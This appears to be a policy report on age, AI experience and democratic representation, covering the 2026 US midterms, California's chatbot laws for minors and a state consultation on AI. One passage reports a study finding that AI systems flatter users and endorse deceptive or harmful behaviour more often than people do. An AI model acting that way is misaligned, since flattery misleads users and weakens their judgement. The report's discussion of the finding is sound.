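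Althaus's 2003 book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, draws on a more demanding idea of an informed preference. It cites the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as what they would prefer if they had perfect information, including what they would learn by living with the results of each choice. By that standard, frequent chatbot use does little to qualify people to judge AI laws, because it teaches them about the product but not about life under different rules.

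Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing knowledge of particular facts. Gilens (2001) showed in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* that facts about a specific policy, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, influence Americans' political judgements in ways that tests of general knowledge miss. Some of the evidence came from randomised experiments. A survey on AI could likewise tell a random half of its respondents which safety tests the law already requires, then ask everyone whether the government has done too little.

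## The 2026 United States midterm elections

Older Americans use AI least and vote at the highest rates, so the electorate has less experience with AI than the adult population that surveys usually try to represent. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, however, the electorate's age mix probably made it slightly less pessimistic about AI than that population, and there is little sign that AI decided many votes.

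### Who voted

About 124.3 million Americans voted, up from about 112 million in 2022, according to University of Florida estimates cited by the League of Women Voters (2026). That was 49% of eligible voters. Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026), which quotes the Washington Post, ranks the turnout second among midterms in more than a century, just behind 2018.

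The best early evidence on voters' ages comes from the Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS conducted for major news organisations. SSRS surveyed about 79,500 people between 19 October and 3 November (Mesa, 2026, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*). The table compares the age groups in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) with approximate census shares for all adults.

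| Age | Share of all adults | Share of voters | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 11% | −9 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 28% | −6 |
| 50–64 | 23% | 26% | +3 |
| 65+ | 23% | 35% | +12 |

People aged 50 and over made up 61% of voters but only 46% of adults.

A group's share of the vote depends on its size and its turnout. *Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years* (2026), by CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, estimates that 27% of people under 30 voted, give or take 2 points. If people under 30 were 20% of eligible voters and overall turnout was 49%, their share of the vote should be 20 × 27/49, or 11%, which matches the Voter Poll's finding. If people aged 65 and over were about a quarter of eligible voters, their turnout was nearly 70% by the same calculation, about two and a half times that of people under 30.

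Young people's share of the vote fell from 12% in 2022 to 11% in 2026. Contreras (2026) points out in *Gen Z dumps Republicans* that a smaller share does not mean fewer young people voted, because everyone else may have voted more. CIRCLE's early estimate of youth turnout was 27% in both years. The 2026 figure may change, since estimates based on exit polls can overstate turnout and CIRCLE plans to update it with voter file data in spring 2027.

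### Fewer chatbot users and slightly fewer pessimists

Pew's February survey gives chatbot use and expected harm to society for each age group. Reweighting those figures to the ages of actual voters shows how the electorate would differ from the public if voters resembled other people of their own age. For chatbot use, the calculation is

0.11 × 66 + 0.28 × 61 + 0.26 × 42 + 0.35 × 23 = 43.3%.

The same calculation using the shares of all adults gives 48.9%, which matches the 49% that Gottfried and colleagues published. The table shows the results of this method for three other questions, the last from Annenberg's summer survey. The changes are calculated before rounding.

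| | All adults | Voters | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 48.9% | 43.3% | −5.6 |
| Use one daily | 23.7% | 20.3% | −3.4 |
| Expect AI to harm society | 39.7% | 38.3% | −1.3 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68.1% | 68.0% | −0.1 |

Chatbot use falls four times as much as expected harm because age groups differ far more in their use of AI than in their opinions of it. The share of people aged 50 and over was 15 points higher in the electorate than in the adult population. Among the younger people displaced by this shift, 64% used chatbots, compared with 27% of the older people who replaced them. This 37-point difference, multiplied by 15%, gives the 5.6-point fall in use. For expected harm, the figures are 44% and 36%, so the same shift produces a fall of only 1.3 points.

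The age mix of the 2026 midterm electorate tended to make it less hostile to AI, because young people vote least and are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. The argument from unequal use implies the opposite, that an electorate with fewer AI users will be more hostile. The age mix made no difference to support for regulation, since the youngest and oldest groups both wanted more regulation than people in between did.

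The real shortfall in users was probably smaller than 5.6 points. Voters are better educated than other people of their age, and graduates use AI more. In the Voter Poll, 47% of voters had a degree, compared with a little over a third of American adults. If graduates were 25 points more likely to use chatbots, as they were to use AI in the *Mind the Gap* surveys of workers, their larger share among voters would reduce the shortfall by nearly 3 points. Chatbot use probably also rose between February and November, though that would affect voters and non-voters alike.

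### How the age groups voted

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 6 November they had at least 253 seats in the House, including 43 gains, and at least 54 in the Senate, including seven taken from Republicans. In two large surveys, Democrats did best among young voters, but the surveys differ on which party won the oldest voters. The table gives early figures for the House vote from the Voter Poll, as ABC News reported them on 4 November, and from a separate NORC survey that CIRCLE analysed.

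| Age | Democratic, Voter Poll | Republican, Voter Poll | Democratic, NORC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 72% | 25% | 66% |
| 30–44 | 60% | 36% | 56% |
| 45–64 | 51% | 47% | 51% |
| 65+ | 48% | 51% | 53% |

In NORC's survey, Republicans won 46% of voters aged 65 and over and trailed Democrats by 7 points. In the Voter Poll, Republicans led the same age group by 3 points. Because the two surveys disagree on which party these voters favored, anyone attributing their views to a lack of experience with AI would first need to know how they voted.

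Unequal turnout across age groups affected the parties' results much more than the balance of opinion on AI among voters. In the Voter Poll, Democrats led by about 10 points overall. If each age group had voted the same way but in proportion to its share of the adult population, the lead would have been about 16 points. This estimate is rough because non-voters might have chosen differently from voters their age. If older voters' higher turnout affected AI policy in 2026, it probably did so mainly by helping Republicans, whatever those voters thought about AI.

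### How much AI mattered to voters

Most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Mesa reports that 44% of voters cast their House vote to oppose President Trump and 16% to support him, and that roughly a third called the war with Iran a crucial factor.

Young voters, who use AI heavily and worry about it most, had similar priorities. CIRCLE reports that 52% placed the economy and jobs among the country's top three issues, followed by health care (42%), the war in Iran (27%), immigration (26%), education (21%) and climate change (20%). AI was not among the leading answers.

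Survey answers about jobs may include some concern about AI. Most adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs, and a 24-year-old who cannot find office work might blame AI but still choose "the economy and jobs". CIRCLE found that 73% of young voters who felt they were falling behind economically voted Democratic, compared with 51% of those who felt they were getting ahead. These figures don't show how many of the first group blamed AI, high rents or something else.

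Polls taken before the election show strong opinions about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in late September that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% of 1,000 respondents opposed an AI data centre in their local community and 11% supported one. Even Republicans opposed one, by 52% to 18%.

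But a widespread preference affects votes only when voters care about it more than other issues and the candidates differ on it. A voter who wants stricter guardrails may care more about grocery prices, or may have to choose between two candidates who say much the same about AI. Local disputes over data centres probably met both conditions in some places, since a county official can approve or refuse a particular building. Experience with chatbots also makes little difference to opinion in these disputes. In Annenberg's surveys, heavy users and non-users opposed new data centres about equally.

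A ballot measure on AI would be a clearer test than a contest between parties. But ballots are secret, so researchers would still need a large survey of people who voted on the measure to learn how each age group voted.

### Which party voters trusted on AI

Neither party had a clear mandate on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September found that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle it and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and 8 on the cost of living.

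Voters aged 18 to 29 trusted Democrats more on AI by 32 points, while those aged 45 to 64 trusted Republicans more by 15. Seven weeks later, the younger group voted Democratic by an even larger margin, though it might have done so regardless of AI. The older group also voted Democratic, by 4 or 5 points. The two polls interviewed different people, and some voters may have changed their minds in between. But if AI had been decisive for many people aged 45 to 64, they should have leaned Republican.

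*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found a different balance in early October, with 32% of respondents trusting Democrats on AI, 23% trusting Trump and Republicans, and 44% trusting neither party or unsure. The share who trusted neither party or were unsure was smaller on immigration (20%) and on jobs and the economy (26%).

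The two polls differ partly because respondents who can answer "neither" often do. In the New York Times/Siena poll, only 18% did not pick a party. The "neither" option does not explain why Democrats did better in Navigator's poll, where 58% of those who picked a party chose them, compared with 49% in the Times/Siena poll. Navigator asked about "Trump and Republicans" together, which may have reduced the party's support. UMass had found in September that 57% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% thought he had handled it well.

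The 44% is more troubling for democratic oversight than either party's lead. Voters can use an election to reward or punish a party only if they have some idea of what it would do, and in 2026 that was hard to tell. Rothschild describes Trump as pressing for unrestrained AI development, other Republicans as more nuanced, and Democrats as lacking a common plan. This uncertainty about the parties' plans affected voters whatever their age and however much they used AI.

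Opinion was also unstable. Among men aged 55 and over, Navigator's net favourability for AI (the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) rose from −10 in September to +12 in October, close to the +10 of December 2025. Their experience with AI cannot have changed that much in a few months. News coverage is a better explanation, since warnings from AI leaders filled the news in September and Trump held a summit with technology companies soon afterwards. Chance is another, as it can move a subgroup's results by many points.

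Party loyalty may come to matter more than news or experience. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. That 24-point gap is nearly twice the age gap in Pew's question about harm to society, though the questions differ.

### Chatbots as a source of election information

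Unequal AI use could also affect elections by changing where people learn about them. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates may form a different impression of them than a neighbour who relies on television.

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed between 12 and 18 October were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. Most of them wanted information about candidates or issues. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly one chatbot user in six used them for election information.

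Young people were probably over-represented in that group. In May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters about their plans, and 15% said they intended to get political information from chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to say so. The drop from 15% to 8% doesn't necessarily mean that people abandoned their plans, because "political information" covers more than the elections and registered voters are more interested in politics than other adults.

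If the 8% had the same age profile as chatbot users in general, they would make up about 7% of the people who voted. Even a chatbot with a consistent political slant would then have directly reached only a small part of the electorate, though that could still matter in a close race. AI summaries in search results probably reached far more voters. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults read such summaries, including many older people who never used a chatbot.

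### Money from AI companies and safety groups

Before the midterms, the AI industry set up several super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It favoured a single, light set of national rules over separate state laws. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

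Groups that wanted stricter safety rules organised too. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm in February 2026. AI companies disagreed about regulation, and their money went to both camps.

This spending works against the electorate's tilt towards people with little AI experience, because it gives more influence to some of the country's most experienced users. It can also affect elections without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Some of the groups' early advertisements were about subjects such as immigration and did not mention AI, so a voter persuaded by one could help elect a candidate without knowing the candidate's position on AI.

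The public was already suspicious of the industry's influence. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes a national survey from April in which people could pick up to three industries with too much influence over American politics. In that survey, 34% chose technology and AI companies, behind oil and gas companies at 40%. In a July survey of closely contested districts, 65% had an unfavourable view of AI companies and 23% a favourable one. In October, however, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83% with Anthropic's, Dario Amodei.

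The effect of the spending is hard to establish. Committees often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, so a high success rate would not show that the money changed the results. The spending may have influenced politicians more than voters, since a legislator who expects a costly campaign against them may drop a bill before it reaches a vote.

### The age of Congress

Members of Congress are older than the people they represent. When the last Congress before these elections first met, in January 2025, the average House member was about 58 and the average senator about 64. The Constitution contributes to this by setting minimum ages of 25 for the House and 30 for the Senate.

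Pew's rates of chatbot use among older Americans are a poor estimate of use in Congress, whose members are nearly all graduates with demanding office jobs. There is little good evidence of how much members use AI themselves. The House announced in September 2025 that it would provide Microsoft's Copilot to thousands of staff, but staff access is weak evidence of members' own use. Age can also be a poor guide to individuals. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, began studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 72.

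Critics of old legislatures often rely on embarrassing moments. In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could stay in business without charging its users, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran advertisements. People who have never used a product may not know which questions to ask about it. They may also be slow to notice when a rule is out of date, which matters for AI because it changes every few months.

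Legislators do not have to rely on their own experience, however. They vote on drugs, aircraft and nuclear power without having worked with any of them. Congress has several ways of making up for what its members do not know:

- Personal and committee staff, many of them in their twenties and thirties, draft bills and brief members.
- The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office has had a dedicated team for assessing science and technology since 2019.
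- Committees can call witnesses and, if necessary, compel them to appear.
- Special groups can study a subject at length. A House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats spent most of 2024 on AI and made 89 recommendations. One of its two chairs, Jay Obernolte, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

These resources have gaps. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced long technical studies for members. Much of the expertise on the most advanced AI systems is held by people at the companies that build them. The Senate held nine closed forums on AI in 2023, and the guests at the first included Zuckerberg, Altman and Elon Musk. A legislator with little independent knowledge can learn a lot at such a meeting but may struggle to tell technical advice from lobbying. Hiring more staff with technical training would probably help more than electing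 younger members.

Staff cannot make up for a difference in priorities. They can explain how an AI system might affect entry-level jobs, but a 70-year-old member still decides whether that matters more than the cost of medicines for pensioners. If Congress neglects young people's interests in AI, the reason may be that older people vote more and hold most of the seats, which lessons in using chatbots would not change.

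It is also hard to find an important vote on AI that divided legislators by age. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from a larger bill, so nearly all senators, old and young, voted the same way.

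## Laws on children's use of AI chatbots

Young adults vote less often than older people, and people under 18 cannot vote in most elections. Many minors use chatbots, and legislators in California and elsewhere are writing rules specifically for these users. Adults, some of whom have little experience with chatbots, are therefore deciding how some of the most frequent users may use them.

### How many teenagers use chatbots

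In a Pew survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, 64% said they used chatbots (CBS News, *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*), and about three in ten used them daily (Jungco, 2026, *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*). Both figures are close to Pew's for adults under 30 (66% and 31%). Teenagers' use therefore exceeds that of the oldest adults by about as much as young adults' use does, but teenagers have far less political power.

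Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that just over half of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and 12% had used them for emotional support. More teenagers expected AI to be good for them than bad, but among adults, those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

In the United Kingdom, the online safety charity Internet Matters found in 2025 that 64% of children aged 9 to 17 used chatbots. Its sample included younger children than Pew's, so the share among British teenagers was probably higher.

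Parents tend to underestimate their children's use of chatbots. In Pew's survey, only 51% of parents said their teenager used them. Even if all of those parents were right, at least a fifth of the teenagers who used chatbots had a parent who didn't know or wasn't sure. This is a practical problem because California's newest law relies heavily on parents.

### What California's laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also meet this definition. The rules can therefore apply to chatbots that help with schoolwork as well as to those that simulate a romantic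 partner.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI. Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. The table compares the two laws, and its entries for SB 1119 are based on the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

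| | 2025 law | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Which users get special protection | Those the company knows are under 18 | Those whose age check, usually a signal from their device, puts them under 18; or all users, if the company prefers not to check |
| Time | A reminder to take a break at least every three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Memory of past conversations | No rule | Off by default |
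| Push notifications | No rule | Off by default |
| Emotional manipulation | No rule | Reasonable measures against romantic interest, excessive flattery, claims to be human or conscious, and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for all users, including referral to crisis services | Also, if a threat is credible and imminent, notice to a parent with a linked account or a direct route to a helpline |
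| Checks on companies | Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Also risk assessments before release and, for large companies, independent audits by 2029 |

Only a parent can change the default settings, and only through an account linked to the child's. A 17-year-old whose parents never set up a linked account cannot lift the two-hour limit. The same limit applies to an 8-year-old, and it covers both homework help and companionship. But it applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on one company's chatbot can switch to another's.

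Lecher (2026) writes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is less strict and lets a company offer the child a direct connection to a helpline instead. The company must try to tell a parent once it knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot.

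The change from one law to the other may also leave a gap in protections for children. Adam's Law deletes the 2025 law's special duties towards minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties should lapse on 1 January 2027, when most California laws passed in 2026 take effect. The replacement duties start six months later. Unless another statute covers those months, companies will not have to remind children to take breaks during them.

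### Who shaped the laws

Three Democratic legislators, Steve Padilla, Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote Adam's Law, the 2026 law. Bereaved parents campaigned prominently for both it and the 2025 law. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died after forming an attachment to a chatbot, testified at several hearings on the 2025 law, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Adam Raine's parents backed the 2026 law. Two of the three legislators also spoke as parents. Wicks said that being "the mom of two little girls" motivated her work (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026)).

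AI companies also played a large part in shaping these laws. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill by Bauer-Kahan that would have barred minors from using any companion chatbot capable of certain harmful behaviour. Early in 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored the vetoed bill, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after other child safety groups objected to its content and the process, but Adam's Law built on its framework, and OpenAI supported the final law. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to word rules in other states to exempt some of their key products.

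The bill also changed in ways companies had asked for. The June draft allowed punitive damages and banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, a term trade associations called subjective. The final law omits punitive damages and bans flattery that is out of proportion to the context. It also requires audits every two years instead of every year, though a privacy group had recommended that change as well.

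Teenagers' influence is less evident. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, credits lawmakers, families and safety experts, and the only young person it names is Adam Raine. That is weak evidence, because teenagers may have testified or met legislators without being mentioned. Encode, one of the groups that supported the bill and wanted it to be stronger, began as a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded at 15, but it now employs adult professionals.

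The law gives children one formal role. By January 2028, and every two years thereafter, companies must test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Children can thus help improve the controls, but adults have already decided what the controls will restrict.

### A stricter default in Europe

In November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions. Under the proposal, children aged 13 to 15 could use them with a parent's consent.

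Both approaches let parents decide, but with opposite defaults. A 14-year-old in California can use a companion chatbot unless a parent or the company blocks it, while under the European proposal a 14-year-old would need a parent's consent. The difference matters most for children whose parents do nothing, perhaps because they do not know that their child uses chatbots. These children would keep limited access in California but have none under the European proposal.

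Austria, Belgium, Germany and Malta let 16-year-olds vote in the 2024 European elections, so some teenagers helped elect the parliament that passed the resolution. But the proposed limit would apply only to people under 16, who could not vote in any member state.

### Protection and its limits

Few people think children must consent to every rule that protects them. Adults require children to wear seat belts and ban the sale of alcohol to minors without asking them, partly because children are worse at judging long-term risks.

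Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them, is a further reason not to defer to chatbot users. A 2026 study in *Science*, cited in the Assembly committee's analysis, found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Even one conversation with a sycophantic system left participants more convinced that they were right, and users came to trust such systems more. If frequent use makes people trust a flattering chatbot, it may also make them worse judges of this harm. A legislator who has never used a chatbot may see the danger more clearly, but only with good evidence from other people.

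Legislators sometimes receive poor evidence. A supporter of Adam's Law told the committee that 20% of students had "engaged in a romantic relationship with AI". The figure probably comes from a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in which 19% of high school students said that they or someone they knew had done so. One student's relationship could account for dozens of those answers. Someone who spent time with teenagers might have doubted that one in five had such a relationship.

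Lawmakers can also underestimate benefits. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the time limits would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. TechNet has a commercial interest in fewer limits, but Pew's figures support its point: more than four times as many teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork as for emotional support. Most of the cases legislators heard about involved emotional support. That focus is understandable because such use can end in death, but a limit on all use is a poorly targeted response.

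Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed the 2025 bill. In the veto message, which CalMatters reproduces, he wrote that adolescents must learn to use AI safely and that the state could not prepare them by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". A year later he signed Adam's Law, which restricts teenagers' use without banning it.

The law has exceptions for some cases in which its protections could harm children. A company does not have to notify a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm, and chatbots can still give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But a child with a neglectful parent still depends on that parent to change the settings.

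### The right to be heard

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters that affect them. Governments must give those views due weight, according to the child's age and maturity. The United States signed the convention in 1995 but never ratified it, so it does not bind California.

Article 12 gives children a say but not a veto, and that say does not depend on their knowing more than adults do. It resembles the all-affected principle, which supports a say for older people who never use AI. Someone who accepts that argument for a 75-year-old non-user has some reason to accept it for a 15-year-old who uses a chatbot every day. Children should be asked for their views, even though their lesser maturity may justify giving those views less weight.

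Asking teenagers would probably have revealed disagreement with adults. The closest good evidence is about social media. In 2023 Pew found that 69% of American adults supported limits on how much time minors could spend on it, compared with 34% of teenagers. Requiring parental consent to open an account had the support of 81% of adults and 46% of teenagers. But most teenagers (56%) supported requiring users to verify their age. Teenagers may feel differently about chatbots, which they use more for schoolwork, but legislators should not assume that parents share their children's views on time limits.

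Adults also disagree among themselves about such rules. On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom also signed a law that requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged him to veto it, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

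### Votes at 16

One remedy is to let some of the affected young people vote. In Oakland and Berkeley, which are partly in Wicks's district, 16-year-olds can vote for school board members, but not for the state legislators who wrote the chatbot laws.

The British government introduced a bill in February 2026 that would lower the voting age to 16 for every UK election where it is now 18, according to Full Fact's *Is the government delivering on its pledge* (2026). Sixteen-year-olds can already vote in some Scottish and Welsh elections. The UK government's *Votes at 16* (2026) argues that decisions made now will affect young people for the rest of their lives, which is plausible for AI policy.

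The Representation of the People Bill was not yet law in late November. The House of Commons held its final vote on the bill on 2 September (Ayes and Noes, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026), and the House of Lords debated it in committee on 24 November (BOVF, *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords*, 2026). Proposed amendments would keep the voting age at 18, set it at 17 or require a referendum on lowering it (House of Lords, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026).

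About 1.7 million people would gain the vote, according to a parliamentary briefing quoted in The Cambridge Town Owl's *MPs pass the Representation of the People Bill at Second Reading* (2026). Around 48 million people were registered for the 2024 general election, so the new voters would make up only about 3% of the electorate even if they all registered.

Austria lowered its national voting age to 16 in 2007. Markus Wagner and colleagues found that voters under 18 there chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did. In Scotland, Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner found that people who could first vote at 16 were still voting at higher rates in their early twenties than people who had to wait until 18. These findings are evidence against the worry that 16-year-olds would vote carelessly or lose interest, but they do not show that governments changed any policy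 in response.

Letting 16-year-olds vote would probably not have stopped Adam's Law, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. But it might have led legislators to ask whether a 17-year-old needs the same time limit as an 8-year-old.

### Youth panels

Children under 16 need another way to be heard. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child consulted more than 700 children when it wrote its 2021 guidance on children's rights in the digital environment. Governments can also set up permanent youth councils or reserve places for young people on citizens' panels, as some panels do.

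Young people's advice can influence a law only if legislators have time to consider it before they decide. Australia's online safety regulator has had a youth council since 2022. But in November 2024, when parliament was considering a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, the committee examining the bill gave the public about one day to comment. Parliament passed the bill that month.

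## California's public consultation on AI

A government can also ask people what they think about AI between elections. In May 2026, California invited every resident to say online how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do about it. About 2,700 people took part. Their responses gave officials useful ideas, but people who answer an open call are a poor guide to what Californians in general think.

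### How the consultation worked

Engaged California is the state's programme for online public discussion. California's Office of Data and Innovation runs it, with advice from universities and research institutes. The state had already used it with people affected by the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 and with its own employees. The consultation on AI was the first open to everyone, and it had four stages:

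1. Between 7 May and 2 July 2026, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), people could fill in an online questionnaire. It asked how AI had affected their job, how they expected it to affect the economy, and what the government should do.
2. Staff used AI to find themes in the answers.
3. Officials held a lottery among participants who had volunteered for live discussions, as the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* explains. The people selected met online in small groups with facilitators.
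4. Governor Gavin Newsom announced the final report on 13 October.

According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the strongest support were that the state should hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Individual participants suggested bias tests before companies release a model and more openness about data centres. The questionnaire was about work, but jobs do not appear in any of the three themes.

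### Using AI to sort the answers

According to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, staff asked a large language model plain-language questions about the comments, such as which themes were emerging, and used it to categorise and summarise the comments for the report. Jarrett Krumrei, who manages the platform, said the approach also helped officials find policy ideas in comments that people had not framed as proposals.

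That can help people who don't write like lobbyists, but it can also introduce errors. Suppose someone writes, "My manager now checks everything I do with AI." A model might count this as support for a law against workplace monitoring, when the writer only wanted a better manager. Summaries also tend to omit rare ideas, so if few retired people took part, their particular concerns could disappear. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), AI helps officials digest large amounts of public input but can obscure what is authentically human.

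Outsiders can check this kind of sorting if they have the comments and the instructions that staff gave the model. In the earlier exercise with state employees, the Office of Data and Innovation recorded its prompts and the model versions it used. Government Technology reports that the state has also made raw data available for independent analysis. One person could also check the sorting by hand, since reading everything would take about six working weeks at five minutes per participant.

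The use of AI may also have put off some sceptics, as it can when AI helps run a deliberation. But sorting answers afterwards is less intrusive than moderating a discussion, so the effect here may have been small.

### Who took part

Engaged California reported 2,706 participants in its consultation on AI, or roughly one in 11,500 of the state's approximately 31 million adults. When the state consulted its own workforce of about 247,000, more than 1,450 people responded, or about one in 170. Employees probably heard about that consultation from their employer, while most Californians may never have heard about the one on AI.

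The state's results page, Engaged California's *What we heard*, gives the total and says that officials worked to get answers from diverse groups. Neither that page nor Newsroom America's account of the governor's announcement breaks the total down by age, occupation or experience with AI, or says how many people joined the live discussions. The state has much of this information, because the platform asked participants for their industry, age, gender, race and ethnicity, according to Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026).

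Such a breakdown should appear beside the headline results because readers need it to interpret them. DHM Research's *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* (2026) found in April that 54% of employed Californians used AI at work at least sometimes. If 90% of the consultation's participants did, the consultation's report would mostly contain the views of AI users, whereas if only 30% did, it would lean towards people with little experience of AI.

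### How an open call selects people

People could take part only if they had internet access, heard about the consultation, cared enough to respond and found the time. Each of these conditions favours some people over others.

News of a consultation often spreads through networks of people who are already interested. For example, a message on democracy.community shared the link with people who follow new forms of democracy, who are not typical Californians. Jeffery Marino, director of the Office of Data and Innovation, told Government Technology that the insights depend on the quality of the state's outreach. Staff had a dashboard that showed gaps in who was responding, which they could use to decide where to advertise more.

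People who don't use AI were probably less likely to take part because the subject interested them less. The website welcomed people "experienced with AI or not", but a retired person or a roofer might still assume that a questionnaire about AI and work was meant for someone else. On the other hand, having more free time may have made retired people more likely to respond.

It is therefore hard to guess whether older people were over- or under-represented. The hypothetical figures below show how much small differences in response rates could affect their representation. In example A, older people are less likely to respond, perhaps because they have less access or interest. In example B, they are more likely to respond because they have more time.

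| Age | Adults | Share of adults | A: responses per 100,000 | A: share of responses | B: responses per 100,000 | B: share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 15 million | 48% | 12 | 67% | 6 | 33% |
| 45–64 | 10 million | 32% | 7 | 26% | 9 | 33% |
| 65+ | 6 million | 19% | 3 | 7% | 15 | 33% |

Both examples produce about 2,700 responses, close to the real total. The response rates of the youngest and oldest groups differ by only nine people in 100,000, but the make-up of the responses depends on the ratio between the rates. In example A, the youngest group responds at four times the rate of the oldest. The share of people aged 65 and over falls from 19% to 7% in example A and rises to 33% in example B.

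Respondents' opinions would differ less from those of all adults than their ages would. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025), in *Carnegie California AI Survey*, found that privacy was among the greatest AI-related worries of a little under two-thirds of Californians under 45, 76% of those aged 45 to 64, and 82% of those 65 and over. At those rates, privacy would be among the greatest worries of about 72% of all adults, compared with 69% of respondents in example A and 74% in example B.

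Overrepresentation of people with a strong interest in the subject could distort the results more. A research project surveyed 1,400 adults for TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025) and sorted Californians into groups by their attitudes to AI. The most alarmed group made up 19% of the public and tended to be older and highly engaged in politics, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mapping California's AI Tribes from Optimists to Alarmed Populists*. If its members were three times as likely as everyone else to answer an open call, they would supply 41% of the responses. Reweighting by age would not correct this, because politically engaged 70-year-olds would stand in for 70-year-olds who pay no attention to politics.

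### Retired people in a sample of the workforce

The live discussions were for a smaller group, chosen by lottery only from people who had answered the questionnaire and volunteered. The group was meant to represent workers, not all adults. It was to be "reflective of the California workforce", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*. A syndicated column on ArcaMax described the group more broadly as "random and representative".

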